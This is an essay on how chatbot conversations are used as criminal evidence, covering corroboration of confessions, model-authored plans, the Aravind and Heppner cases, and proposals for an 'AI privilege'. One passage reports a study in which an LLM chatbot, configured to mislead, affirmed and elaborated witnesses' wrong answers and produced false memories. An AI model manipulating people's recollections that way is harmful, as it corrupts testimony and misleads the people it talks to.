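If a man tells a chatbot that he strangled a stranger in 2019, but he doesn't name the victim and the police find no body or matching missing person, prosecutors cannot convict him on the message alone. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court required federal prosecutors to produce substantial independent evidence that a confession is trustworthy. Many states apply an older version called the *corpus delicti* rule, which requires some evidence apart from the confession that someone committed the crime. Schaefer's case would easily have met this requirement because 17 cars in the parking lot were damaged.

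A second message in the same log can't corroborate a confession, because it too is only the defendant's word. The Dutch code of criminal procedure also bars a conviction based solely on the defendant's own statements, and Israeli courts require "something extra" to support a confession made outside court. England has no such general rule.

The Supreme Court held in *Warszower v. United States* (1941) that the federal requirement doesn't apply to statements made before the crime, so it doesn't cover messages about a plan. This matters less than it sounds because prosecutors must still prove that the defendant carried out the plan, or at least did enough to be guilty of an attempt or a threat.

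The corroboration rule protects people who confess to imaginary crimes much better than it protects people who falsely confess to real ones. If a lonely man falsely tells ChatGPT that he started a fire he saw on the news, the burnt hillside and signs of arson may satisfy the *corpus delicti* rule by showing that someone set the fire, even though they don't connect him to it.

### One plan, two authors

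A chat log contains the model's words as well as the defendant's. On 19 November 2026 Israeli police announced the arrest of a man from northern Israel on suspicion of planning to murder his wife, and said he had shared the plan with ChatGPT. The evidence lawyer Liran Ohayon, who had not seen the messages, wrote about the arrest for Arutz Sheva and asked how a court should read such a conversation. He imagined two users whose screenshots both contain a detailed plan to kill a wife.

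Suppose two chat logs each describe a husband who waits in the garage until his wife comes home at 9:15 on a Tuesday and strangles her with a rope. The first user typed the time, place and method himself, then asked how to avoid getting caught. The second typed "I'll kill her" in a rage, the model replied with the whole scenario, and he answered "maybe".

The first user's log is straightforward evidence. Every detail in it is his own statement, and a jury could easily infer that he had thought hard about killing her.

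The second user's own statements are a threat and the word "maybe". Prosecutors could argue that he adopted the rest under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), which covers a statement that a party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" (University of Iowa, *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*). A party can adopt someone else's statement implicitly, so he need not have written "I agree". Ohayon points out that the length of the answer doesn't settle whether he did. Depending on the context, "maybe" could mean that he accepted the plan, was hesitating, or was continuing an earlier conversation that the screenshot leaves out.

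Prosecutors may not need to prove adoption. The federal definition of hearsay covers statements by a person, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map pin was not hearsay because Google Earth had placed it automatically. By that reasoning, a judge could admit the model's scenario as context for "maybe" and tell the jurors not to treat it as the defendant's account of his intentions. The jurors would then see both plans, and the only safeguard would be their willingness to keep track of who wrote each one.

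They would need to look at the messages on either side. If the second user had first typed "write me a plan", the request itself would be strong evidence against him, even though the model wrote all the details. If he had answered "make it Thursday, she works late", he would have been improving the plan. If he had said "maybe" and then asked for a lasagne recipe, we could infer very little about him from the scenario. The time of 9:15 also matters. Without information about the wife's working hours, the model could match them only by chance, so an accurate time suggests that he had typed them in earlier.

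Ohayon thinks a court should consider who wrote what even before trial, when it decides whether to hold a suspect. In Israel, the standard of proof is lower at that stage, and the judge may rely on evidence that would be inadmissible at trial. A detailed plan makes a suspect look dangerous, but much less so if the chatbot supplied the details.

### When the messages are stories

Even if the user wrote the messages, they may be fiction rather than a statement of what the user believed or intended. In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged Arjun Aravind, 17, with murdering his mother and 14-year-old brother at their home in Acton. CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the district attorney, Marian Ryan, said Aravind had used ChatGPT to create characters and "Gothic novel kind of stories" that seemed to concern threats to his family's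 survival. Aravind has pleaded not guilty.

American courts have dealt with violent fantasies before. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew with people he met online. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap in 2013, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and a federal appeals court agreed with the judge in 2015. The kidnapping dates Valle and his contacts had set had passed without anyone acting, and the supposedly real plans looked much like the conversations the government admitted were fantasy. In *State v. Skinner* (2014), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that prosecutors shouldn't have read a defendant's violent rap lyrics to the jury without a strong connection between the lyrics and the shooting.

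A California statute that took effect in 2023 offers a more precise test. Judges must treat creative work as having minimal value as a truthful account unless it was made near the time of the crime, is sufficiently similar to the crime, or contains factual details that were not public. The statute wouldn't bind a Massachusetts court, and a prompt for a horror story might not count as creative work, but the factors make sense for chats too.

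Aravind's stories look significant because they resemble the facts of the case. At his arraignment in October, prosecutors said the storylines involved the deaths of his parents, stealing a vehicle and living in it for a short time, according to Boston 25 News' *New details* (2026). Police had found him in his mother's car, which contained bedding and workout equipment. Living in a stolen car is an unusual detail to find in both the stories and the arrest, whereas plenty of teenagers write about murder. The match is incomplete, because his father is alive and the plot involved the deaths of his parents, not his brother.

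Prosecutors have stronger evidence if Aravind also asked a direct question, without the characters or plot of a story. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about killing his mother hours before he killed her, which they call "obvious planning", according to Boston 25 News' *Acton teen accused of killing mother, brother due in court* (2026). WHDH's *Acton teen charged with murdering mother, brother due back in court* (2026) gives the wording as "How to murder your family".

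The messages' exact wording and timing still matter. At the October hearing, prosecutors described that day's messages as inquiries about his mother's death, which he could have sent after she died. When IBTimes UK published *Massachusetts Teen Arjun Aravind Used ChatGPT to Script Chilling Gothic Murder Stories*, investigators had not established exactly when the victims died, and the authorities had not released the full conversations. Nobody outside the case can yet say which parts of the stories he wrote himself.

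The same log could help the defence. Aravind's lawyer says he didn't realise his mother and brother were dead until after his arrest, and the court ordered a mental health evaluation. Months of stories about threats to his family might be evidence that he was delusional, though to a prosecutor they look like rehearsal.

### False confessions and leading questions

People confess to things they haven't done, sometimes without pressure. More than 200 people are said to have confessed to kidnapping Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. But most of the research concerns confessions to the police. In a 1996 experiment reported in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type letters on a computer and warned them not to press the ALT key. The computer crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing it, which none had done.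 When the typing was fast and a planted witness claimed to have seen the mistake, every student signed a confession. About 65 percent came to believe they had pressed the key, and 35 percent made up details. When the typing was slow and there was no witness, 35 percent still signed, but none believed they had pressed it.

The students admitted only to hitting a wrong key, but real cases suggest that the problem extends to serious crimes. In *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (2004), Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions to the police, most of them to murder. Of the false confessors who went to trial, 81 percent were found guilty. Jurors evidently find it hard to believe that an innocent person would confess.

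Those findings do not apply directly to chatbots. Interrogators can hold a suspect for hours, lie to him about the evidence and hint that he can go home if he confesses. A chatbot user can close the app, so he has much less reason to confess falsely. That makes a spontaneous admission like Schaefer's more believable than the same words after a long interrogation.

Chatbots may be able to distort what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a short video of a robbery and then questioned them about it. Some answered a written survey with misleading questions, some answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and some talked to a chatbot based on a large language model, which affirmed their wrong answers and elaborated on them. A control group received no misleading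 questions. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on about 36 percent of the relevant answers, and the effect had not faded a week later.

The researchers set up their chatbot to mislead people, and the participants were remembering a stranger's crime, so none of them came to believe they had robbed the shop themselves. But something similar could realistically happen to someone who was drunk on the night of a fight and asks a chatbot to help him work out what happened. If the model keeps suggesting what he might have done and agrees with each guess, he may end up with a vivid account that began as speculation. A lawyer who suspects this needs the whole conversation, because the leading question may come several pages before the confession.

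### Detail and timing

Prosecutors can answer many of these doubts by pointing to details that only the criminal would know. In ordinary false-confession cases, such details are weaker evidence than they seem. *The Substance of False Confessions* (Brandon Garrett, 2010) examined the cases of people whom DNA tests later exonerated. In 36 of the 38 cases with usable records, police had reported that the confession included specific details of the crime. Innocent people couldn't have known most of those details, so the police had probably revealed them during questioning, intentionally or not.

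A chatbot is less likely to contaminate a confession in this way because it usually has no inside knowledge of the crime. If a user typed the location of a hidden knife before the police found it, the model couldn't have told him where it was. But this argument fails if the detail was already in the news, or if a model could have guessed it, such as that the killer wore gloves. Investigators should compare the time of the message with the first public report of the detail, and check whether the user or the model mentioned the detail first.

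The timing of a message can make it persuasive even when the wording is innocent. Abugharbieh's alleged question about garbage bags could have come from curiosity, but it would then be a remarkable coincidence that he asked it that week. Ohayon accepts that a chat can greatly strengthen a case when it matches the suspect's searches, purchases or movements. If the man who answered "maybe" had bought a rope the next morning, it would hardly matter that the idea first came from the model.

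## Can a suspect's chats about the case be protected?

Some suspects use a chatbot to prepare their defence. These chats have a better claim to protection than a confession typed on impulse, because they resemble communications the law already protects, such as a client's letter to his lawyer. But in the leading American case, *United States v. Heppner*, the judge refused to protect such chats.

### Heppner's 31 documents

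Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022. In 2025 he received a subpoena from a federal grand jury, a panel that investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges. His lawyers' discussions with the government made clear that he was the target. On his own initiative, he used Claude to write reports on the charges he expected, the facts and law he might argue, and his defence strategy.

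The grand jury charged him with defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million, and FBI agents searched his home in early November. His lawyers told the government that the agents had seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and claimed privilege over them. The government agreed to set the documents aside unread until the judge ruled.

Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, wrote that no court in the country seemed to have faced the question before. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had typed information he learned from them into Claude, had created the documents to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude, and much of the ruling rests on that concession.

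### The three elements of attorney-client privilege

Rakoff applied the law of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Under that court's test for attorney-client privilege, a communication must be between a client and an attorney, be kept confidential, and be made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of these elements, and possibly all three.

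On the first element, Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff thought this was enough to defeat the claim. He added that every recognised privilege depends on a human relationship, such as a client's relationship with a licensed professional who owes him duties and can face discipline. (He took this point from the law professor Ira Robbins, who opposes a new privilege for AI.)

The second element was confidentiality. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". Rakoff also cited what Judge Stein had said a month earlier about ChatGPT users who share their chats voluntarily. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from the confidential notes a client makes for his lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his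 notes with a third party.

Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of the chats, was perhaps a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". Because they hadn't directed him to use it, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner had intended to get legal advice *from Claude*. He concluded that Heppner had not, because Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended seeing one.

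This part of the reasoning is hard to defend. If Heppner wanted Claude's advice, his claim fails because Claude is not an attorney, and under Rakoff's test it is irrelevant whether he wanted his lawyers' advice instead. A client who uses a chatbot without a lawyer's direction therefore loses whichever advice he wanted. The disclaimer is also poor evidence of what Heppner wanted, since he evidently went on to get reports about his defence.

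Heppner later gave the material to his lawyers, but giving an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. If it did, a fraudster could protect his account books by sending them to a law firm.

Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of the information from the lawyers was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Roth and Wexler insist that *Heppner* was about whether the chats were privileged at all, not about waiver. That is true of the main ruling, but the footnote still matters to clients. A client who tells Claude that he took the money hasn't waived privilege over a conversation in which he told his lawyer the same thing, any more than the diarist did. But if he pastes in his lawyer's email, he has disclosed the privileged communication itself, and on Rakoff's view he has probably lost the privilege.

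### Why the documents were not work product either

Unlike a privileged conversation, work product does not have to be a communication with anyone. For example, a lawyer's private notes on cross-examining a witness qualify. Heppner prepared his reports because he expected an indictment, so they look like a better fit for this doctrine than for privilege.

Rakoff rejected the claim because the Second Circuit describes work product as material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative. Rakoff explained that the doctrine exists to give lawyers privacy while they develop their theories and strategy. Heppner's lawyers also conceded that the reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them, so disclosing the reports would not reveal the lawyers' thinking.

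Heppner relied on *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge of the same court protected a litigant's own preparations without requiring that a lawyer direct them. That decision did not bind Rakoff, and he disagreed with it.

Some courts would have reached the same result even if Heppner had not used a chatbot. Roth and Wexler cite a 2017 Alabama case in which a defendant emailed himself notes on what he wanted to discuss with his lawyers. The judge refused to treat the notes as work product because precedents in that region exclude anything a client prepares.

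### What if the lawyer tells the client to use Claude?

Rakoff left open whether chats are protected when a lawyer directs the suspect to use a chatbot. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, the chatbot "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional who acts as a lawyer's agent.

He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant who worked for a law firm, refused to tell a grand jury about his communications with one of the firm's clients. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the Second Circuit, reasoned that a lawyer may need an accountant to understand a client's affairs, just as he may need an interpreter to understand a client who speaks a foreign language. The privilege can therefore cover what the client tells the accountant, provided the client speaks in confidence and wants legal advice from the lawyer rather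 than the accountant's own advice.

That last condition could leave many chats unprotected even when a lawyer suggested them. If a lawyer asks her client to use Claude to put three years of bank transfers in date order before their next meeting, she is using Claude much as the law firm used Kovel. But if she tells him to ask Claude whatever he likes about his chances, he is seeking Claude's opinion rather than hers.

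Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) suggests that practitioners will find Rakoff's remarks about different facts more interesting than his ruling. Practitioners should be careful about relying on those remarks, which are qualified by "might arguably" and are not a holding. A lawyer's instruction to use Claude also doesn't change Anthropic's privacy policy, so Rakoff's confidentiality objection could still apply. A lawyer can reduce that problem by choosing a commercial version of Claude, because Anthropic does not by default train its models on what customers type into those versions (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, 2026).

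The instruction would probably help more with work product protection. A document that a lawyer requests to prepare for a trial is almost by definition prepared "at the behest of counsel". Work product protection also survives disclosure to outsiders better than attorney-client privilege does, because it is usually lost only when the disclosure makes the material likely to reach the opponent.

### What has happened to Heppner since

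Heppner went on trial in April 2026, according to HPPR's *Former executive of company with unique Kansas bank charter goes on trial* (2026). After three weeks, a jury convicted him of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors.

The documents may have made little difference to the verdict. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes a fabricated debt of $141 million, backdated documents and falsified minutes of a board meeting in its press release, *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, but doesn't mention Claude. Heppner had created that paper trail years before he asked a chatbot about it.

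Heppner was due to be sentenced in October, but the court postponed the hearing without setting a new date. *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he has replaced his Quinn Emanuel lawyers and plans to appeal. On 20 November a Delaware magistrate ruled that he was entitled to have two affiliates of his former company advance his defence costs, but whether they must pay depends on their finances, according to *Beneficient Founder Wins Legal Fee Ruling In Chancery* (Rutz, 2026).

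An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which could decide whether a defendant's own preparations count as work product. It could also avoid the question, because appeals courts generally uphold a conviction despite a mistake that did not affect the verdict. Prosecutors would have a good argument that the jury would have convicted Heppner without the documents. For now, *Heppner* is one trial judge's opinion, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

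### Is a chatbot a notepad or a third party?

Several critics think Rakoff went wrong by treating Claude too much like a person. Guo (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, compares Claude to a notepad. Courts have protected notes that clients made for their lawyers in Google Docs and Google Slides, and she observes that those courts didn't seem to care that the software wasn't an attorney. She thinks a client who privately uses Claude to prepare to talk with his lawyer should have the same protection.

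But Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the outcome and think Heppner would probably have lost even if the FBI had found the same material on a legal pad. They compare his chats to Google results he later gave to his lawyer, or to a talk with a knowledgeable friend, neither of which is privileged.

These positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what the client wrote. A list of things he wants to tell his lawyer is a draft of his side of a privileged conversation, so there is good reason to protect it. Legal research is much less like such a draft, even if he plans to bring it to the meeting. Heppner's reports may well have contained both.

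Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong, but they reject the comparison with a notepad because people consult chatbots to learn things. If every legal question typed to Claude counted as a note to oneself, a client could ask it hundreds of pointless questions and keep them all secret. To keep the same questions to a human expert secret, the client would have to show that he needed the expert's help.

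Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, also view Claude as a tool, but for a different reason. They argue that telling a secret to an outsider normally destroys the privilege because the outsider might testify about it, have to hand it over, or choose to repeat it. Claude can't do any of these things, they say, so typing to it is no more a disclosure than saving a file online.

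Langan and colleagues defend Rakoff against this argument, replying that Claude could repeat a secret if Anthropic had used the chat for training. (Langan is a law clerk to a federal judge in upstate New York, and his co-authors were summer interns there.) Researchers have gotten language models to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from their training data, and in 2026 a team extracted substantial portions of copyrighted books from several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that remembers earlier conversations might also be able to disclose what a user told it in them.

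This shows little more than that the risk isn't zero. A popular book may appear in the training data many times, whereas a suspect's chat would probably appear once, and a stranger would have to happen on a prompt that made the model reproduce it. Langan and colleagues accept that the risk might be small enough to be reasonable. Roth and Wexler think that incriminating details about an identifiable client are unlikely to reach outsiders this way, and that the law only requires a client to take reasonable steps to keep a secret.

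Rakoff's better argument is that Anthropic's terms allow it to store a chat, let its staff review it and give it to the police. This argument doesn't depend on the nature of the software. But Curl and Kshirsagar point out that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms. If such terms destroy confidentiality, almost anything a client writes online for his lawyer could lose its privilege. The American Bar Association has advised lawyers since 2017 that they may send client information over the internet if they take reasonable precautions, and it would be strange if a client lost his privilege by doing the same.

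Curl and Kshirsagar also cite a 2024 decision in which the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service did not eliminate a user's reasonable expectation that his emails would be private from the government. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, four months after *Heppner*, makes Rakoff's reasoning look even weaker. Both rulings concerned the Fourth Amendment, and neither decides what counts as confidential for privilege. But they make it harder to argue that information stops being confidential whenever people share it with a technology company.

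Rakoff could have decided the case without the privacy policy. Heppner had lawyers, but they had not asked for the reports, and Claude is not a lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar think Rakoff should have relied on those facts alone.

### Did the client need the chatbot?

Roth and Wexler would replace the argument about tools and persons with a test that courts already use for people. When a client shares information with someone who isn't a lawyer, courts ask whether the client needed to do so to get legal services from the lawyer. They argue that it has never mattered whether the lawyer or the client chose the helper. In *Kovel*, Judge Friendly saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer had found and one the client had brought along. In 2020 the Second Circuit protected communications that included a consulting firm the client had retained, because the firm was essential for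 interpreting large quantities of data.

This is a serious problem for Rakoff's reasoning, which relied heavily on the lack of direction from counsel. Under Roth and Wexler's test, a client could claim privilege for a chat in which he used a chatbot to translate his account of an arrest for his lawyer because he speaks little English, or to turn a confused story into a timeline the lawyer could follow. He would have to prove that he needed the help, perhaps with a sworn statement from his lawyer, and the crime-fraud exception would still apply.

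How much the test would help depends on how strictly judges read "necessary". Friendly wrote "necessary, or at least highly useful". The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, requires the helper to be nearly indispensable or to serve some specialised purpose. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the Second Circuit held that a conversation with an outsider isn't privileged merely because it significantly helped the lawyer. Most people who ask Claude about their case find it convenient, which isn't enough under the stricter versions of the test.

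Roth and Wexler want the test to cover some clients whose lawyers are too busy to do the research. They admit that the classic cases involved lawyers who lacked a skill, such as a foreign language, but argue that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned the language. But almost every lawyer could use more time, so unless judges applied the test strictly, nearly any legal question to a chatbot could pass it.

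A case-by-case test is also unpredictable, which is why the Supreme Court rejected one for therapists in *Jaffee*. A defendant who asks Claude for help cannot know whether a judge will later consider that help necessary. Roth and Wexler see an advantage in letting judges develop the rule gradually, but a cautious suspect would have to act as though he had no protection.

They also concede that Heppner might have lost even under their test. A fuller record could have shown that he didn't need Claude to get legal services, which seems likely because a team from a major law firm was already representing him. They object that Rakoff never gave him a chance to prove otherwise.

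### Who can afford confidential help?

Curl and Kshirsagar worry most about clients with less money. They put the hourly cost at $50 to $150 for a legal interpreter, $100 to $200 for a paralegal who organises documents, and $300 to $500 for a forensic accountant. Clients who pay these people to help them communicate with their lawyers can keep their privilege, but they may lose it if they use a chatbot for the same job, because of a privacy policy they never read.

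Heppner, who spent $59 million on his Dallas mansion, is an awkward example for this argument, but a rule made in his case also applies to a defendant whose public defender has twenty minutes for the case. Roth and Wexler note that public defenders in San Francisco recently risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases, and that some people accused of minor offences have no lawyer.

The argument is strongest for tasks such as translation, where the chatbot replaces a person whose presence would not have destroyed the privilege. It is weaker for a client who asks Claude for a second opinion on his lawyer's advice, because a rich client who asks a friend for one has no privilege either, unless the friend is a lawyer.

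### Civil litigants who won

On the same day that Rakoff ruled against Heppner, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled for a chatbot user. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The defendants asked for her AI-assisted material and argued that she had waived any protection by typing the information into the chatbot.

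Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that the material was work product. According to Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026), the court reasoned that it reflected her mental impressions and that she was effectively acting as her own attorney. Using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because a waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. The court called AI programs "tools, not persons". It did not decide whether attorney-client privilege also covered the chats.

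Six weeks later, a federal court in Colorado agreed in *Morgan v. V2X*, another employment discrimination case brought without a lawyer. The court said the rules protect the mental impressions and legal theories a self-represented litigant develops with AI. But V2X had asked only which AI tool Morgan used, to check whether he had exposed the company's confidential documents, and the court ordered him to name the tool. Since nobody had asked for his prompts, Roth and Wexler think the remarks about work product were arguably unnecessary to the decision. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a third civil case involving a self-represented litigant, the court also ruled in favour of work-product protection.

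These cases are little help to a criminal suspect who has a lawyer. A litigant who represents herself does the work of both client and lawyer, so protecting her preparations also protects a lawyer's. Heppner's lawyers were doing that work separately, so the reports he made on his own with Claude were not their work.

The reasoning about waiver also helps a suspect less in a criminal case. The *Morgan* court thought it highly unlikely that an opponent would get the chats "absent some legal process to compel it". But a suspect's opponent is the government, which can and does obtain search warrants, unlike an employer in a discrimination suit. One could reply that the government might get a warrant for any document a person owns, and that this possibility doesn't make the document less confidential. But a judge could find that *Warner* and *Morgan* were about a different kind of risk.

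A defendant who represents himself has a much better argument than Heppner had. Even the Second Circuit's narrow definition might cover what he prepares, because he is his own counsel. Roth and Wexler describe a poor defendant who must judge a plea offer, choose a jury and plan cross-examinations alone. If the government could read his discussions of strategy with a chatbot before trial, it would learn things about his defence that it could never demand from a lawyer.

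### The civil and criminal rules

On wording alone, the criminal rule gives broader protection. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16(b)(2)(A) protects "reports, memoranda, or other documents made by the defendant", or by his attorney or agent, during the investigation or defence of the case. The government can't overcome this protection by showing that it needs the documents. Heppner's prompts fit the rule's description almost perfectly.

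Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) also protects material that a party prepares for litigation, but the other side can obtain it by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. The rule gives stronger protection to the opinions and legal theories of a party's attorney or other representative, and some courts have extended the stronger protection to litigants who represent themselves.

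Rakoff held that Criminal Rule 16(b)(2)(A) did not apply to Heppner's documents because it limits only pretrial discovery. A federal criminal defendant who asks for certain government evidence may have to hand over some of his own in return, and the rule is an exception to that duty. FBI agents took Heppner's documents from his home under a warrant whose validity he did not challenge, and the government never asked for them in discovery.

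The civil rule is weaker as written but may protect more in practice, because a civil opponent normally has to use discovery to get a litigant's private preparations, and the rule applies whenever he tries. A criminal defendant can refuse to hand over his reports in discovery, but agents can still take them if they find them on his laptop. He must then rely on the judge-made version of the work-product doctrine, which in the Second Circuit centres on lawyers.

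Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong to assume that this judge-made doctrine covers only lawyers' work, because both sets of rules expressly mention the parties. Langan and colleagues reply that he had little choice, since the Second Circuit had used the phrase "by or at the behest of counsel" for more than 20 years and a trial judge must follow the appeals court above him. That is a better defence of Rakoff than of the rule. The Second Circuit has described the doctrine as "now codified" in Rule 16(b)(2), without explaining why a rule that names the defendant should protect only material prepared by or for his lawyer.

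Even if the Second Circuit changed its approach, Heppner might not benefit. Courts have let grand juries obtain work product when the government shows a substantial need for it, and Roth and Wexler accept that prosecutors might have been able to show such a need in his case.

### An English suspect's chances

Someone in Heppner's position would start from a more favorable rule in England. Litigation privilege there can protect a client's confidential communications with a third party, even if no lawyer directed them, when their dominant purpose is to prepare for litigation the client reasonably expects. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied this privilege to a company's internal investigation because the company reasonably expected a criminal prosecution, even though nobody had charged it yet.

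A suspect's claim to privilege might fail because the chats were not confidential. In *Munir* (2026), a case about immigration lawyers' use of AI, the Upper Tribunal remarked that putting a client's documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The tribunal was dealing with professional misconduct and did not have to decide whether a suspect's own chats were privileged, so an English criminal court could take a different view.

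A court would have good reason not to take the tribunal's remark literally. A chat in a private account is not in the public domain in any ordinary sense, because other members of the public can't read it. English law also allows a client to show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence without losing the privilege against everyone else. A court that did take the remark literally would have to explain why OpenAI's access to a chat amounts to publication.

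### Confessions with no lawyer or lawsuit in view

None of these arguments covers an ordinary confession. Guo's notepad and Roth and Wexler's necessity test both depend on the client trying to get help from a lawyer, and the plaintiff in *Warner*, who had no lawyer, was pursuing a lawsuit. When Ryan Schaefer told ChatGPT about the cars he had damaged, he was not preparing to consult a lawyer, and there was no case to prepare. He did ask about his chances of arrest, but that did not amount to preparing a defence.

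A user can't protect a confession to a chatbot just by typing "for my attorney" above it, since he would have to prove that the label was true. He also can't protect it by hiring a lawyer afterward and giving her a copy.

| Who used the chatbot | What it was used for | Was it protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner, a suspect with lawyers, acting on his own initiative | 31 documents about his expected charges and defence | No | Claude is not an attorney, the chats were not confidential, and no lawyer had requested them |
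| A client whose lawyer directs the use | Helping the lawyer understand or prepare the case | Undecided | Rakoff said Claude might arguably count as the lawyer's agent under *Kovel* |
| The plaintiff in *Warner*, representing herself | Preparing an employment discrimination case | Yes, as work product | She was preparing for litigation, and using ChatGPT did not disclose the material to her opponent |
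| The plaintiff in *Morgan*, representing himself | Reviewing evidence in an employment discrimination case | Yes in principle, but he had to name the tool | The civil rule covers a self-represented litigant's preparations; nobody had asked for his prompts |
| Someone who confesses with no lawyer or lawsuit in view | Talking about a crime | No | The chat has no connection with legal advice or preparation for a case |

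## Should the law create an AI privilege?

Existing law doesn't protect an ordinary confession to a chatbot, so keeping one out of evidence would require a new rule. Sam Altman has campaigned for such a rule since 2025 under the name "AI privilege". The term could mean secrecy for everything a person types or only for a few kinds of advice, and Altman's statements have suggested both.

### What OpenAI has asked for

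Altman raised the idea of an AI privilege before OpenAI had a practical use for one. He told The Atlantic that society may "decide there's some version of AI privilege", as Altchek reported in *Sam Altman says society may decide we need AI-client privilege*. He raised it again in June 2025, during The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. On 13 May a magistrate judge had ordered the company to preserve all its output logs. On 3 June it asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, calling it "sweeping, unprecedented" in its objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025).

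Two days later Altman wrote on X that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", and that the dispute made discussing AI privilege more urgent. Claims Journal (2025) reported that he also promised to fight "any demand that compromises our users' privacy". Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights.

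A privilege might not have stopped that order, since preserving a record doesn't disclose it. It would have been more useful to OpenAI later, when the court made the company hand over 20 million chats.

In July the podcaster Theo Von asked Altman what legal rules existed for AI. Altman replied that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives and that, in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that". He called this "very screwed up" (Kumar, 2025, *'Not covered under legal privilege'*). According to Quartz, he wanted the problem addressed "with some urgency" and claimed that the policymakers he had spoken to agreed. Von said he didn't talk to ChatGPT much because of privacy, and Altman thought that made sense. OpenAI therefore has a commercial as well as a legal reason to want a privilege.

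Altman went further in September, telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that the government "cannot get" what people tell a doctor or lawyer and that AI should have the same protection. Newsio's *Why is Sam Altman losing sleep?* (2025) describes his proposal as complete confidentiality for anything a user says to a chatbot. Patients have less protection than that now, since a Californian on trial for a crime has no physician-patient privilege.

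Altman was more careful in writing. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), he said OpenAI was "advocating for this with policymakers" and that there would be exceptions, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. But those exceptions concern when OpenAI's reviewers may read a chat, and he didn't say when a court could. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, repeated the call for a privilege the next day in a speech reported in Asia Business Daily's *Jason Kwon, OpenAI CSO, Delivers Keynote at GPA on the 17th*.

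Other developers have said less about privilege. In March 2026 a lawyer for Anthropic, Mengyi Xu, called the tension between product safety and user privacy one of the "hardest questions" the company faces every day, as Whitford reported in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (2026). Her remark did not address what courts should do. A Google manager attended the February 2026 hearing where Arizona legislators approved a privilege bill, but he endorsed a different bill, about protecting children.

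### The case for protecting users

Supporters note that people already use chatbots as advisers, often because they have nobody else. Roth and Wexler point out that a criminal defendant who can't afford a lawyer has no constitutional right to a free one unless the court actually sentences him to jail. Civil litigants have no general right to a free lawyer even when they face jail, and immigrants fighting deportation have no statutory right to one.

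The second step is that people need to be candid to get good advice. Alexander Kolodin, the Arizona legislator who sponsored the privilege bill, said they must be able to describe everything relevant, including "things that they might have done wrong". A lawyer with more than 30 years in small practices makes a similar case in Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn't Be* (2026). She wants her clients to research their own cases with AI, even though some lawyers complain about clients who bring them unlawful contracts drafted by ChatGPT.

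The hard question is whether candour depends on a privilege. The *Jaffee* majority's argument that a privilege deprives courts of little evidence applies poorly to chatbots, because people already make damaging statements to them without one.

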